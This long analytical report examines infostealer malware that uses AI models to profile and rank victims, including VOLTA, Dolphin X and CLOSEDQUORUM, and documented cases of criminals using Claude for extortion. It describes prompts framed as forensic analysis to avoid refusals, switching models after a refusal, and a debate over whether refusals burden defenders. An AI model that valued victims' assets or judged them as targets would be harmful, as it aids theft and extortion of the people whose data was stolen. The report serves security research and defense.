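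At a temperature of 1.0, the model would choose something other than "high" in 40% of runs, compared with about 3% at 0.2. Fetterman takes the low setting as a sign that the attacker wants accuracy and consistency. The low setting does make the labels more consistent, which would help someone who reads many of these reports and wants similar accounts to get similar labels. But it can also make them less accurate. If the right label is "low", the model would be wrong 90% of the time at 1.0 and 99.99% of the time at 0.2.

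### The target assessment

VOLTA sends the bundle together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the material it has to work on. The prompt is about 240 words long, Infobae reports, citing Wired. It gives the model the role of "a forensic intelligence analyst" and asks for a report, whose main parts The Indian Express lists:

- a summary of the person
- what the person does
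- what the person's assets are worth
- the person's "opsec", short for operational security, meaning how well they protect themselves.

The model also has to cite evidence for its claims. If the report says that Owen, the invented victim from the previous section, works at the dental supplier, it should cite the Slack workspace or the lunch orders. Models sometimes make things up, and citations let a criminal check a claim without going back through the whole log. They don't guarantee that the reasoning is sound, though. If Owen shared his laptop with his brother, the report could combine them into a 23-year-old dental supply employee who doesn't exist, and still cite a real source for every detail.

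In the part about assets, the model sorts the victim's valuables into low, medium and high tiers. Help Net Security writes that it ranks them by how easily they can be turned into money, while ITPro writes that it ranks them by financial value. Fetterman's wording, "ranked by monetization", could mean either. The two rankings can differ. For example, a thief might sell an $80 Roblox item in an afternoon, while a login to an employer's cloud account could bring in thousands of dollars but only from a specialist buyer.

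The part on security habits includes a judgment of the victim's passwords. This is useful to a thief because someone who reuses a password has probably used it for accounts that are missing from the log. Fetterman doesn't list passwords among the bundle's contents, but a model can't judge them without seeing them or a description of them, so VOLTA probably sends more than Fetterman lists.

The prompt also tells the model to look for links between separate facts, such as a Wi-Fi password that matches the victim's last name. An ordinary program could check for that match, but it would be much less likely to detect that a password combines a college mascot with an old house number unless its programmer had anticipated that pattern. A model can find patterns that nobody listed, which is its clearest advantage over the keyword searches that criminals already use.

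Fetterman describes the model's job as being to "stretch the data", and some of the links it finds will be coincidences.

### The model ranks one person's assets

Fetterman says the prompt also asks for an opinion on how suitable the victim is as a target. The criminal could learn from the answer that Owen is worth pursuing, but not whether he is a better prospect than the other people whose data arrived that day, because each request contains only one victim's file.

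VOLTA leaves the comparison of victims to whoever reads the models' assessments. The notes for the Talos Takes episode of 4 November describe attackers using AI "to rank victims by their potential monetization value", which is a fair summary of what a criminal might do with several assessments.

The labels may not make it easy to compare victims, because a criminal who looked only at the labels would rate accounts of different value the same. A model might mark Owen's Roblox account "high" because it is the best thing he has, and an office manager's payroll login "high" because it could expose a whole company.

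Even so, the reports could save a lot of time. Reading raw logs from 500 victims would take almost 42 hours at five minutes per log, the rate assumed earlier. If a criminal can read each target assessment in one minute, all 500 would take a little over eight hours. This only saves time if the assessments are good enough to trust, and nobody outside the operation knows whether they are.

### What happens when a model refuses

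AI companies train their models to decline some harmful requests, and many add separate filters; these measures are known as guardrails. If a model refuses VOLTA's request, the malware sends it to the next model in the chain. Ordinary software often has a backup model too, usually in case of an outage. Because VOLTA also switches models after a refusal, Fetterman reasonably concludes that its author expected some refusals.

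If all three models fail, VOLTA sends the stolen data without an assessment, according to TechRadar. It does the same when a copy has no OpenRouter key. Refusals by the models can therefore, at most, leave the criminal to sort the data without their help.

A refusal also comes too late to keep the file private, because by the time Claude declines, Owen's details have passed through OpenRouter to the company running the model. He never agreed to share them with these companies, though they have no reason to rob him and their records might help an investigation.

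### Nobody has published a reply

VOLTA saves the model's answer in a file called AI_Analysis.txt. Talos has not published an example, as Punto Informatico points out, so it is unknown whether Claude, Kimi or Gemini ever did what VOLTA asked. The fallback doesn't show whether they did, because an author might build one after meeting refusals in testing or just because AI models are known for refusing requests.

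It is also unknown whether the valuations would be accurate. The bundle already includes a current value for the victim's Roblox account, which a model only has to repeat. But Fetterman's list of the bundle's contents includes no bank or wallet balances, so unless VOLTA sends them anyway, a model would have to guess whether a wallet holds $20 or $20,000 from details like the owner's age and job.

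Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on defensive security work and found no clear winner, according to its August 2026 newsletter *Sorry, I can't help with that*. The prompt's wording and the analyst role given to the model could change the result drastically, and higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. Valuing a victim's accounts is a different task, but VOLTA also relies on a fixed prompt and an analyst role, so its results could vary in the same way.

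Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment to test the AI step. They would create files for several fictional victims whose assets have known values, send the files to Claude, Kimi and Gemini, and record how often each model complies and how accurate its estimates are. The results would not show what happened in any real theft, but they would replace much of the speculation about how the models value stolen data.

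### Evidence that models can link scattered facts

The best evidence so far is indirect. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could work out who had written a set of online posts. An agent is a model that can take several steps by itself, such as searching the web and reading what it finds.

The main test used 338 people who post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers before giving the agent a description of each person.

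| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 226 (67%) |
| Wrongly identified | 25 |
| No name offered | 86 |

The counts do not account for one person. When the agent gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the experiments with agents cost less than $2,000 in total.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. The researchers also tried it on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with some details removed. It correctly identified nine, as far as the researchers could tell from checking the matches themselves.

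VOLTA's task differs from this in several ways:

- **The starting point.** The agent had to find out who someone was. VOLTA often has the victim's name and address already and wants to know what the person owns.
- **The information available.** The agent could search the web for more evidence. VOLTA has collected its facts before the request, and its prompt does not ask the model to find new ones.
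- **The answer.** A name is right or wrong. The value of a stolen account depends on who is buying and how soon the victim notices.

The study therefore supports VOLTA's search for links between facts much better than it supports the valuations. If a model can work out a person's name from their hobbies, career and home town, it can probably notice that a Wi-Fi password contains a street name. The study gives no evidence that a model can value a wallet without seeing its contents.

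Lermen and colleagues also stress that the agents did not necessarily outperform people. A skilled investigator would recognize the same clues but need far more time. The case for using a model in VOLTA is similar, because a model is cheap enough to analyze every victim's data, including data a human would never have bothered to read.

### Why the request is hard to tell from honest work

According to Infobae, Fetterman told Wired that the author worded the prompt carefully to avoid suggesting anything openly malicious. The role of forensic analyst helps because real analysts do similar work. When a company finds an employee's data in a stealer log, its security team needs to know whose computer it was, which accounts are exposed and which to lock first. The accounts to lock first are largely the ones a thief would exploit first, so an analyst and a criminal could want nearly the same list.

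Researchers also use models this way, as Flare did in its study of infections. Making models refuse every request involving stolen personal data would have blocked that study as well as VOLTA.

A security team, unlike a thief, rarely needs to know what an employee's Roblox account would sell for, and it has no use for an opinion on whether the employee would make a good target. A request for a private person's home address, a price ranking of their belongings and a judgment of how well they protect themselves should raise more suspicion than the word "forensic" removes. The combination isn't proof, since a fraud investigator might ask for all three to understand why a gang chose a particular victim.

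### Should models refuse more often?

One argument for stricter refusals is that the current ones seem to achieve little. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that guardrails gave little protection against the criminals whose use of AI it examined. VOLTA's request could also cause serious harm and has a fairly narrow honest use. Because the malware automates the request, if Anthropic made Claude reliably refuse it, that one change could affect every VOLTA customer whose first choice is Claude.

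If Claude refused, the customer would get an answer from Kimi or Gemini instead. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency fraudster who switched AI providers by hand when one model began to resist. A refusal by one company therefore has a limited effect unless others refuse too, and Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. But the switch may still leave the criminal worse off, because VOLTA's author presumably had a reason to put Claude first, and a backup's assessment may be worse.

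Talos makes a different objection, that refusals already hinder people trying to stop attacks. It calls this the "safety penalty". Its main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During a breach in July 2026, the model the company mainly relied on refused to analyze forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Delays matter because the intruder may still be inside. According to the August newsletter, as security teams hand more of an investigation to AI agents, a refusal can also halt the work until a person steps in.

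Both sides can be partly right, because the effect of a stricter rule depends on how many requests come from VOLTA. Suppose a rule blocks 90% of VOLTA's requests but also 5% of requests from defenders. If a model receives 1,000 requests from defenders and 10 from copies of VOLTA, the rule blocks 50 from defenders and 9 from VOLTA. If VOLTA sells well and sends 1,000 requests, the rule blocks 900 of them and the same 50 from defenders. The AI companies may have some idea of the real mix, but the public does not. The harm done by blocking a request also varies. A blocked defender may lose an hour or lose control of a network, while a blocked copy of VOLTA still delivers the stolen passwords.

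The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but it is one case, and Talos's summary does not give the length of the delay. Talos goes further and describes attackers as freely using "unconstrained models", but VOLTA fits that description poorly. Its author chose a commercial model with guardrails as the default and prepared for refusals, which would make little sense if an unrestricted model were as good and as convenient.

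Talos wants organizations to be able to set their own guardrails and temporarily lift some of them when they have authorization. That would have suited Hugging Face, but it would also suit a criminal who could pass for an organization, so someone has to check who the customer is. For unchecked customers, there is a stronger case for a narrow refusal. A model could decline to price a private person's belongings and rate that person as a target, but still help a defender decide what to secure first, which is the help a defender most needs. Some criminals would ask the defender's question instead and get a useful answer, which a text filter alone can't prevent.

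## Criminals who used Claude directly to sort and price stolen data

Talos has not published the models' replies to VOLTA's requests, but other criminals have used Claude for similar work. In August 2025, 14 months before Talos described VOLTA, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) reported that one person had used Claude to sort stealer logs and another had used it to decide how much ransom to demand. Both used Claude directly instead of building the request into malware. IT-Online is therefore wrong to say that attackers had to review stolen data themselves before VOLTA.

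### Profiles from stealer logs

The person in the stealer-log case was a member of XSS, a Russian-speaking hacking forum, and showed other members a system for profiling the owners of infected computers. Anthropic says this person has advanced data-processing skills but gives no name, location or number of victims.

The system connected Claude to the logs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model work with outside data, such as a folder of files, without the user pasting it into a chat. According to Anthropic, the forum member used this setup to:

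- read two files that are common in stealer logs, whose names suggest that one describes the user and the other lists websites
- label the websites with categories such as "GAME", "DARK" and "SOCIALINK"
- count the visits to each site and rank the victim's interests
- look for security weaknesses in the victim's browsing habits
- combine the results into a profile of the victim's behavior.

A ranking of interests is different from a ranking by value. Suppose the browser of Owen, the invented victim from earlier, shows 400 visits to a gaming forum, 90 to an online shop and 12 to his bank. A ranking of his interests puts the forum first and the bank last, although a thief would probably care most about the bank. The ranking would be more useful for a scam, because a fake message about a game Owen plays is more likely to fool him than one about a game he doesn't know.

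Anthropic writes that the case shows AI moving into "victim prioritization", but its description includes no prices and no comparison of victims. It describes Claude helping to sort stolen data, which is less than VOLTA uses AI models to do.

It is also unclear how much of the sorting Claude did. Counting visits takes only a few lines of code, but labeling thousands of websites is harder because someone has to know what each site is. Anthropic writes that the forum member used Claude to "implement" the labeling system, which could mean that Claude labeled the sites or that it wrote a program to do so. Such a program would keep working even if Anthropic closed the account.

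Anthropic does not say whether it noticed the account or the forum demonstration first. It reports banning the accounts in several other cases but mentions no ban in this one. The forum demonstration is useful evidence because it happened outside Anthropic's systems, where other people could see it. But people showing off a tool to fellow criminals have a reason to exaggerate. The report also does not link the profiles to any theft of money.

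### Setting ransom demands

The extortion case is closer to pricing stolen data. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing programs and running commands, to steal organizations' records and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Anthropic describes the campaign as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) left out "potentially". Gizmodo reports that the whole operation lasted more than three months. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said it appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States.

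Claude helped with the break-ins, then extracted thousands of records about individuals from the stolen files, including addresses, financial information and medical records, and organized them so they could be used to make money. It also analyzed the organizations' finances to work out how much to demand from them.

In one part of its report, Anthropic says the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but in another it says some exceeded $500,000. If all 17 organizations received demands within the first range, the total would be between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Gizmodo notes that it is unclear how many victims paid or how much. The case therefore shows that a criminal was willing to use Claude's estimates, but not that the estimates were good.

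Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans". The report includes a simulated example for an organization that depends on donors. It lists the organization's budget, cash, salaries and donor records, then sets out four ways to profit from them:

1. Demand money from the organization.
2. Sell the data to other criminals.
3. Extort the largest donors one by one.
4. Combine these approaches.

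The plan gives monetary values for these options and an estimated chance that direct extortion would succeed. VOLTA requires much less of its model, which only has to sort one person's assets into low, medium and high tiers.

Claude also had better data in the extortion case. An organization's accounts show how much cash it has, whereas the published list of what VOLTA sends to a model includes no bank or wallet balances. The least reliable number in a profit plan is probably the chance of success, because accounts can show what an organization could afford but little about whether its directors would give in.

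Anthropic banned the accounts and began work on a classifier, an automated filter, to detect this kind of activity.

### Larger cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, three of which involved sorting or pricing stolen data.

| Case | What the criminals sorted or priced | Reported scale |
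|---|---|---|
| Forum member, 2025 | Browsing data in stealer logs | No figure |
| Extortionist, 2025 | Organizations' records and finances | At least 17 organizations, with demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Stolen logins, keys and payment cards | 1.8 million apps searched for keys by one member |
| Thief with a history of attacking hotel booking platforms, 2026 | Data from one victim | 26 gigabytes, for which the thief wanted $1.5–2.5 million |
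| Political hacker, 2026 | Personal records from leaks and break-ins | Tens of millions of database rows |

ShinyHunters is a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment to keep it private. Its suspected affiliates tested the credentials they found and graded them for resale value. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys developers had left in them. Working keys went straight to a Telegram group organized by source type, with more than 100 types.

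The same person ran a shop for stolen payment cards. Its listings added details about the card and its owner, and buyers could see victims' addresses on an interactive map. Like VOLTA's enrichment, this added facts to stolen data to make it more useful. Anthropic reports that the owner used AI while developing the shop, but not whether Claude itself graded any credentials or set any prices.

The hotel-platform thief wanted three to five times the $500,000 mentioned in the 2025 case, but the comparison means little. The victims were different, the thief hoped to get the money either by extortion or by selling the data, and Anthropic does not attribute the thief's figure to Claude.

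The political hacker, who worked alone, wanted to expose people rather than rob them. The hacker used AI to build a search engine that matched records from older leaks with newly stolen ones. Visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The data included national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The search engine had rules for ranking results, but Anthropic mentions no attempt to price the data.

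Anthropic calls the extra harm that criminals can do with AI "uplift", and considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. It gives no figure for the uplift from sorting stolen data, but it says that several groups, including the ShinyHunters affiliates and the political hacker, "processed stolen data at volumes no individual human operator could manage manually".

That is probably true, but manual work is a weak baseline because criminals could already search millions of stolen records by keyword without a language model. A better test of uplift would compare a criminal using a model with one using ordinary search tools. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

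Anthropic also found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what they found and reviewing the results. Even criminals who automated most of a break-in tended to make these decisions themselves. VOLTA's design is consistent with this, since it uses a model only for advice and leaves a person to decide which victims to steal from.

The evidence about skill is mixed. Anthropic argues that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and the search engine built by one person is a good example. But the forum member in 2025 was already skilled at processing data, so the cases do not show a simple move from experts to beginners. Anthropic also describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found rather than typical misuse, so they are evidence of what some criminals managed to do but can't show how quickly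 the average criminal is improving.

### What Anthropic can see and Talos cannot

Anthropic has access to records of what people ask Claude and how it replies, so it could report that Claude helped set the ransoms, which a victim could not have learned from the ransom note. Talos has the VOLTA program and its prompt, but it has published no answer from a model and identified no victim.

Another laboratory with a copy of VOLTA could repeat Talos's analysis, but nobody outside Anthropic can check Anthropic's cases this way, because the company publishes summaries and simulated examples instead of the original conversations. The press coverage adds little independent evidence, since The Japan Times relied on Anthropic's report and Gizmodo relied on the report and Klein.

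The 2025 report also contains what look like editing mistakes. A sentence in the stealer-log case about refining "evasion techniques and operational reliability" appears word for word in the case of a malware developer, where it makes much more sense. The report also lists the same techniques for a stolen-card shop and a service selling false identities. These errors give little reason to doubt that the cases happened, but they are a reason not to rely on small details that only Anthropic can confirm.

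Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches criminals, and perhaps in showing how capable its models are. But it had little reason to invent the case, because helping someone extort health care providers is bad publicity for Claude.

Even Anthropic sees only part of a crime. Its records may include a ransom figure but not whether anyone paid it. They also include what criminals tell Claude, which may be false. In the ShinyHunters case, for example, the operators claimed that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

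The person named on an account may also not be the one using it. One attacker in that case spent about three weeks using an AI API key stolen from a victim, which made the activity look like the victim's. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its cases probably reflected how criminals use all the leading models. This is plausible, but Anthropic's records can't establish it because they cover only Claude.

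Cisco Talos used a third kind of evidence in its August 2026 study of criminals' use of AI: prompt logs that AI tools had left on the criminals' computers. These logs let outside researchers read some requests without depending on the AI company, but they are incomplete. For one operation, Talos recovered the instructions written for the AI and the resulting tools, but no conversation. The method also works only when criminals leave their files where someone can find them.

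The AI companies may hold the missing evidence about VOLTA. Anthropic could search any requests it has kept for the malware's fixed instructions. A match would show whether Claude refused or wrote the assessment.

### What changes when malware makes the request

A criminal who uses Claude directly to sort stolen data can notice a mistake, such as a profile that gives a victim his older brother's job, then check the files and ask again. VOLTA sends one request with fixed instructions and passes on the reply unless it looks like a refusal or is very short, so a flaw in the instructions would affect every victim.

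A person can also ask about many victims at once, whereas VOLTA has each one assessed separately. For example, someone who had connected Claude to 500 logs could ask which ten were most likely to include access to a company.

VOLTA's main advantage is speed. If infections arrive evenly through the week and stolen sessions last two days, a thief who sorts the logs every Sunday evening would find only about 29% of the sessions still working (2 ÷ 7). VOLTA requests an assessment during the infection, while the sessions are still fresh. Fetterman told Wired, in remarks reprinted by The Indian Express, that criminals who identify valuable targets faster have a better chance of using stolen tokens than those who sort the data themselves.

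The advantage shrinks if the thief sorts every day, since no session would then be more than a day old, and it disappears if VOLTA's operator doesn't read the assessments on Telegram until Sunday.

VOLTA also takes less work to use. The forum member had to build a system and learn how to use it. If VOLTA is for sale, its customers need only an OpenRouter key and a Telegram channel, and they don't have to write prompts. Thorsten Rosendahl of Talos, quoted by IT-Online, calls the model an "automated analyst" that makes it easier to select targets.

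An AI company would see different warning signs in the two cases. Someone who spends weeks sorting stolen data through one account leaves a long series of related requests, which together may reveal the purpose even if no single request does. Each VOLTA request concerns one person and reaches the model through OpenRouter, so it may look like an isolated piece of analysis. But VOLTA uses the same instructions for each victim, so its requests could be easier to recognize once a company knows the wording.

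## Dolphin X, a rented infostealer that ranks infected computers

VOLTA assesses one victim at a time, so its operator has to compare them. Dolphin X, another Windows infostealer, has a feature that supposedly compares victims for the operator. Daniel Kelley, a researcher at the data security company Varonis, found a seller called Kontraktnik advertising Dolphin X on a cybercrime forum. Most public information about it comes from Varonis' *Dolphin X Stealer Targets 300+ Apps and Profiles Users with AI* (2026), published on 22 July.

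### What customers pay for

Dolphin X is also a remote access trojan, so it stays on the computer and lets a criminal control it from elsewhere. Its control panel lists 329 features in ten categories. The theft features cover more than 300 applications, including nine browsers, ten password managers, 65 desktop cryptocurrency wallets and 30 tools for managing cloud services.

The number of features is a poor guide to quality. *DOLPHIN X RAT Technical Deep-Dive, TTPs, Detection Controls & AI-Driven Defense*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76, dates the first advertisement to 10 May 2026 and puts the total at that time at 212. Kontraktnik had therefore either added 117 features in about ten weeks or started counting more things as features.

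Subscriptions cost from $80 to about $230 a month, according to TechRadar's *This devious malware scans over 300 apps to build an AI profile*. Lifetime access costs between $1,140 and $3,420, which is cheaper than paying monthly only after 14 or 15 months. That is a long time in a business where, according to Boyton and Sancho, police acted against three leading infostealers, RedLine, Lumma and Rhadamanthys, between October 2024 and November 2025.

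Customers choose their settings in the control panel, which sends those settings to Kontraktnik's server. The server builds the finished copy of the malware and handles licenses. If police seized the server, they could interrupt the supply of new copies and might learn who the customers are. Talos found no comparable server for VOLTA.

### The AI Profiler

Kontraktnik advertises an "AI behavioral profiler with app usage tracking, risk score, and daily summary." It supposedly tracks the applications a victim uses, the web domains they visit and the software on their computer. Only customers on the top tier, Ultimate, get the profiler, according to ThaiCERT's *New Dolphin X Malware Uses AI to Rank Victims* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team.

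"Risk" here seems to mean value to a thief. Varonis compares the profiler to an automated warehouse sorter that scores and tags each victim, then returns a ranked list of the computers to investigate first. The ranked list is Varonis's interpretation, since the seller's sentence mentions only a score and a summary, but it is a reasonable one because anyone who has scores for 1,000 computers can sort them. UT Austin adds that the list arrives by email each morning, which the Varonis post does not mention.

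Kelley argues that criminals need such a tool because they may control thousands of computers. The largest operators do, but perhaps a typical customer does not. The CLR Team's roughly 150 users collected an average of about 200 logs each in six months. At the five minutes per log assumed earlier, reading them would take 17 hours, or less than three hours a month. A customer with that many logs would pay $150 a month more than the basic price to save that time, though Ultimate may include other useful features. Boyton and Sancho found that some of the team's users were much busier, with 5% infecting more than 200 computers in less than three days.

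### What Varonis examined

Kelley obtained the control panel and studied it and its internet traffic in an isolated lab, but Varonis did not infect a test computer. The panel's features are therefore well established, but most descriptions of what the malware does to a victim are the seller's claims.

Kelley found labels in the panel for starting the profiler, fetching its data and recording a risk score, according to PCrisk's *Dolphin X Malware Uses AI To Rank Victims By Value*. PCrisk concludes that the profiling mechanism exists and is "not merely a marketing claim", which goes a little too far. The labels are stronger evidence than an advertisement because they show that a programmer prepared the panel to record a score, but the score could still be useless or never arrive.

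Kelley could not determine which AI model, if any, produces the score. Хакер's *Вредонос Dolphin X использует ИИ для приоритизации целей* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether the ranking works as the seller promises.

There is no sign yet of victims either. In *Dolphin X Stealer Uses AI to Rank High-Value Victims*, Smith lists a current campaign, the number of infections and a confirmed theft from a real person among the details missing from the Varonis post. The same details are missing for VOLTA. Dolphin X was definitely for sale, whereas Talos only infers that VOLTA was. Even so, nobody has shown that Kontraktnik made a sale.

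### Does the "AI" use a model?

UT Austin notes that fixed rules "wearing an AI label" could explain the scoring equally well. Suppose a program gives a computer three points for a cloud tool, two for a password manager and one for a cryptocurrency wallet. A computer with all three gets six points and goes to the top of the list. This calculation needs no AI and costs almost nothing, and "risk score" would still be an accurate name for the result. Smith describes the score as "operator-defined", which suggests that each customer sets the rules, but Varonis does not mention this.

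The label could also refer to an older kind of AI. In 2024 the developer of Rhadamanthys announced that the infostealer could use AI to find wallet recovery phrases in pictures. Check Point Research examined the component in *CopyRh(ight)adamantys Campaign* (2024) and found classic machine learning, long used in text-scanning software. It could read only the most popular fonts and could not read handwriting. The firm suggests that the AI label may have helped to promote the product. The feature worked within those limits, so the label was misleading mainly about how modern the technology was.

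Researchers could look for three kinds of evidence about Dolphin X:

| Evidence | If fixed rules do the scoring | If a language model does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Connections and instructions | No request to a model | A request to a model, with written instructions |
| Scores for test computers | Change only with items on a list | May change with something no list includes, such as a visit to a tiny local bank's website |
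| Daily summaries | The same sentences with different details filled in | Wording that varies and may comment on unusual combinations |

The request is the best evidence because the other two can mislead. A long list might include the tiny bank, and a model with strict instructions might write nearly identical summaries. The request may be hard to observe, though. If the scoring happens on Kontraktnik's server, someone with an infected test computer would see data leave and perhaps a score come back, but nothing in between. They would then need access to the server or an AI company's records to settle the matter.

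The price is only weak evidence of whether the profiler uses an AI model. Model providers charge for use, so a seller who had to pay for a model would have a reason to offer the profiler only in the most expensive tier. But Kontraktnik also charges extra for some options that disguise the malware, and those don't need a model.

The developer of another infostealer, Bee Stealer, claims that a neural network reads much of each stolen log and writes a profile of the victim in English and Russian. BlackFog (2026), a company that sells protection against data theft, produced a log under controlled conditions and found both profiles in it. BlackFog confirmed that the feature produces a file, which nobody has done for Dolphin X's profiler. However, the test computer held so little browser data that the profile could give only its country, which an ordinary template could also have done. A test computer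 with a detailed invented browsing history would have been more revealing. The profiling also seems to happen after the log reaches the seller's service, where a model would be hardest to detect.

For a victim, the ranking's accuracy matters more than whether a model produced it. But whether Dolphin X uses a model matters a great deal to AI companies. If it uses fixed rules, it sends no requests for a model to refuse, so no change to Claude or any other model would affect it.

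### Why developers and researchers may rank high

Software developers' computers often hold credentials for other systems. These may include SSH keys, which are files used to log in to servers, and database passwords in .env files, where programs store settings. Varonis warns that such credentials often last a long time and give more access than their owner needs. One infected laptop could expose an employer's cloud accounts and customer data.

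University researchers may have the same kinds of files with less supervision. UT Austin's notice, written for institutions in Texas, describes a graduate student's laptop with an unprotected SSH key, a cloud token left over from an earlier project and the password to a lab's database. Thousands of people also come and go at universities, and many use personal computers for research. A ranking that favored cloud tools, SSH keys and password managers would place the student's laptop well above that of Owen, the invented gamer from earlier sections.

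Nobody outside the operation has seen a list that could confirm the notice's headline, which puts researchers at "the top of the list". The notice acknowledges that none of the reporting on Dolphin X mentions universities. The inputs that Varonis describes include the software on a computer and the sites its owner visits, but not whether a stolen key gives access to anything. A student who installed a cloud tool for one class could therefore score as high as the person who runs the lab's servers.

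### What happens to the protection of being one log among thousands

UT Austin argues that the volume of stolen data once protected people, because criminals never read most of it. Ranking infected computers weakens that protection for victims who rank high and may strengthen it for those who rank low.

Suppose a thief has infected 5,000 computers but has time to examine only 50. If the thief picks at random, each computer has a 1% chance of being examined. If a ranking instead puts 100 developers' computers at the top and the thief picks 50 of those at random, each developer's chance rises to 50%, while the chance for the other 4,900 people, including Owen, falls to zero.

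Owen's gain may not last. The thief could sell Owen's log to someone who wants Roblox accounts, or use the extra income to infect more computers. The developers also had less protection to lose than the example implies, because buyers could already search logs for a particular employer's domain. If the ranking is no better than chance, the effect disappears and every victim is back at 1%.

### How Dolphin X differs from VOLTA

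| | Dolphin X | VOLTA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the ranking | Infected computers, compared with each other | One person's assets |
| Timing | Daily, according to the seller | Once, during the infection |
| Evidence of a language model | The word "AI" in the advertisement and panel | Three named models and the instructions to them, all in the sample |

Dolphin X's ranking would help a criminal choose a victim, while VOLTA's assessment would help them decide what to take. Dolphin X's daily ranking can also reflect changes in a victim's life. If Owen started a new job and began logging in to the company's cloud service, his score could rise that week, while a VOLTA assessment from the month before would still describe his old job. However, Dolphin X has to remain on the computer to keep the ranking current, which gives security software more time to find it.

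Fetterman introduced VOLTA as part of "a new idea in the cybercrime world", stealing everything and letting AI sort it. Dolphin X's sellers were already advertising that idea at least three months earlier. Varonis published its findings on Dolphin X in July, and the VOLTA sample first appeared on 11 October, according to IlSoftware.it's *VOLTA-AUTODOXER*. VOLTA's use of a language model is much better documented than Dolphin X's, but neither Talos nor Varonis has published a ranking that either program produced.

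## Other malware that calls AI models, and how common it is

Dolphin X may not use a language model. Researchers have found other malware that does, or has the code to, and three of these programs use a model for different tasks than VOLTA does. QUIETVAULT uses AI to search a computer for secrets, CLOSEDQUORUM to choose what to do next, and NIK C2 to answer whatever its operator asks. Security companies write a lot about such programs, but there is little evidence of how often they reach victims.

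### QUIETVAULT searches with the victim's own AI tools

Many programmers install AI assistants that can read the files on their computers and run commands. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes QUIETVAULT, malware that steals login tokens for GitHub and npm, two services where programmers store and share code. It then uses AI assistants already on the computer to look for other secrets, and uploads what it has found to a public GitHub page.

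An attacker using QUIETVAULT doesn't need an account with an AI company, because the malware uses the victim's. Its AI search only works on computers that already have an AI tool installed, and these mostly belong to software developers. Google listed QUIETVAULT among the malware it had observed in real operations, whereas Talos has not confirmed any victims of VOLTA.

### CLOSEDQUORUM lets four models vote

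CLOSEDQUORUM is malware that steals Windows and browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Malware that stays on a computer usually waits for orders from a person, but CLOSEDQUORUM gets its orders from AI models. In *The Closed Quorum*, Fetterman (2026) calls it the first publicly documented Windows malware to work this way.

The program can query up to four models: DeepSeek and Qwen from China, Mistral from France, and Google's Gemini. It sends them information about the infected computer, and each model picks an action from a fixed list. According to Help Net Security, the choices are to steal data, inject code into another program, or keep the malware running on the machine. The action with the most votes wins. DeepSeek's choice wins a tie, or if DeepSeek gives no usable answer, the choice of the next model in a set order.

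This tie rule gives DeepSeek more power than an equal vote would. When all four models answer, DeepSeek's answer wins if at least one other model agrees with it, because the other two can then do no better than a tie. If each of the other three agreed with DeepSeek 70% of the time, independently of the rest, the panel could overrule it in only the 2.7% of rounds where all three disagreed with it (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

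The models also can't invent an attack, because they choose among functions the programmer has already written, as Al Bayan's *لا تحتاج إلى هاكر.. برمجية خبيثة تستعين بـ4 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للهجوم* points out. The malware sends their decisions and reasoning to the attacker's Discord channel, so a person can still follow what happens.

Talos has not confirmed any use of CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack, and the copy it studied had dummy API keys. But traces in the file led Talos to the developer's posts on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. The posts go back to 2025, which makes it unlikely that CLOSEDQUORUM is just a researcher's demonstration. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that Talos believes the developer meant to provide it to other criminals, each with their own keys. The article also says that refusals, request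 limits, badly formed answers and closed accounts could slow or stop an attack.

### NIK C2 can charge its AI use to the victim

Talos published its findings on NIK C2 on 29 October 2026, two days before its findings on VOLTA. NIK C2 gives a criminal remote control of a Windows computer. It can steal passwords, record keystrokes and lock the screen until the victim pays. It also has a command that sends a request to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and returns the answer to the criminal's control panel. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) explains that the criminal writes each request and can use it to have stolen data analyzed while still connected to the victim's computer.

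NIK C2 sends its AI requests from the victim's computer, and sometimes on the victim's account. If the criminal provides no API key, the malware looks for an OpenAI key in the computer's settings, according to *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI then bills the victim and records the requests under the victim's key. Talos calls this design deliberate. A copy of VOLTA without its own OpenRouter key skips the AI step instead.

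Such bills can be large. Mascellino's article links to a report on a separate theft, in which attackers took an API key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 in AI credits. Most home users have no OpenAI key on their computers, so this part of NIK C2 mainly threatens developers and companies. They might discover the infection when they receive an unexpected bill.

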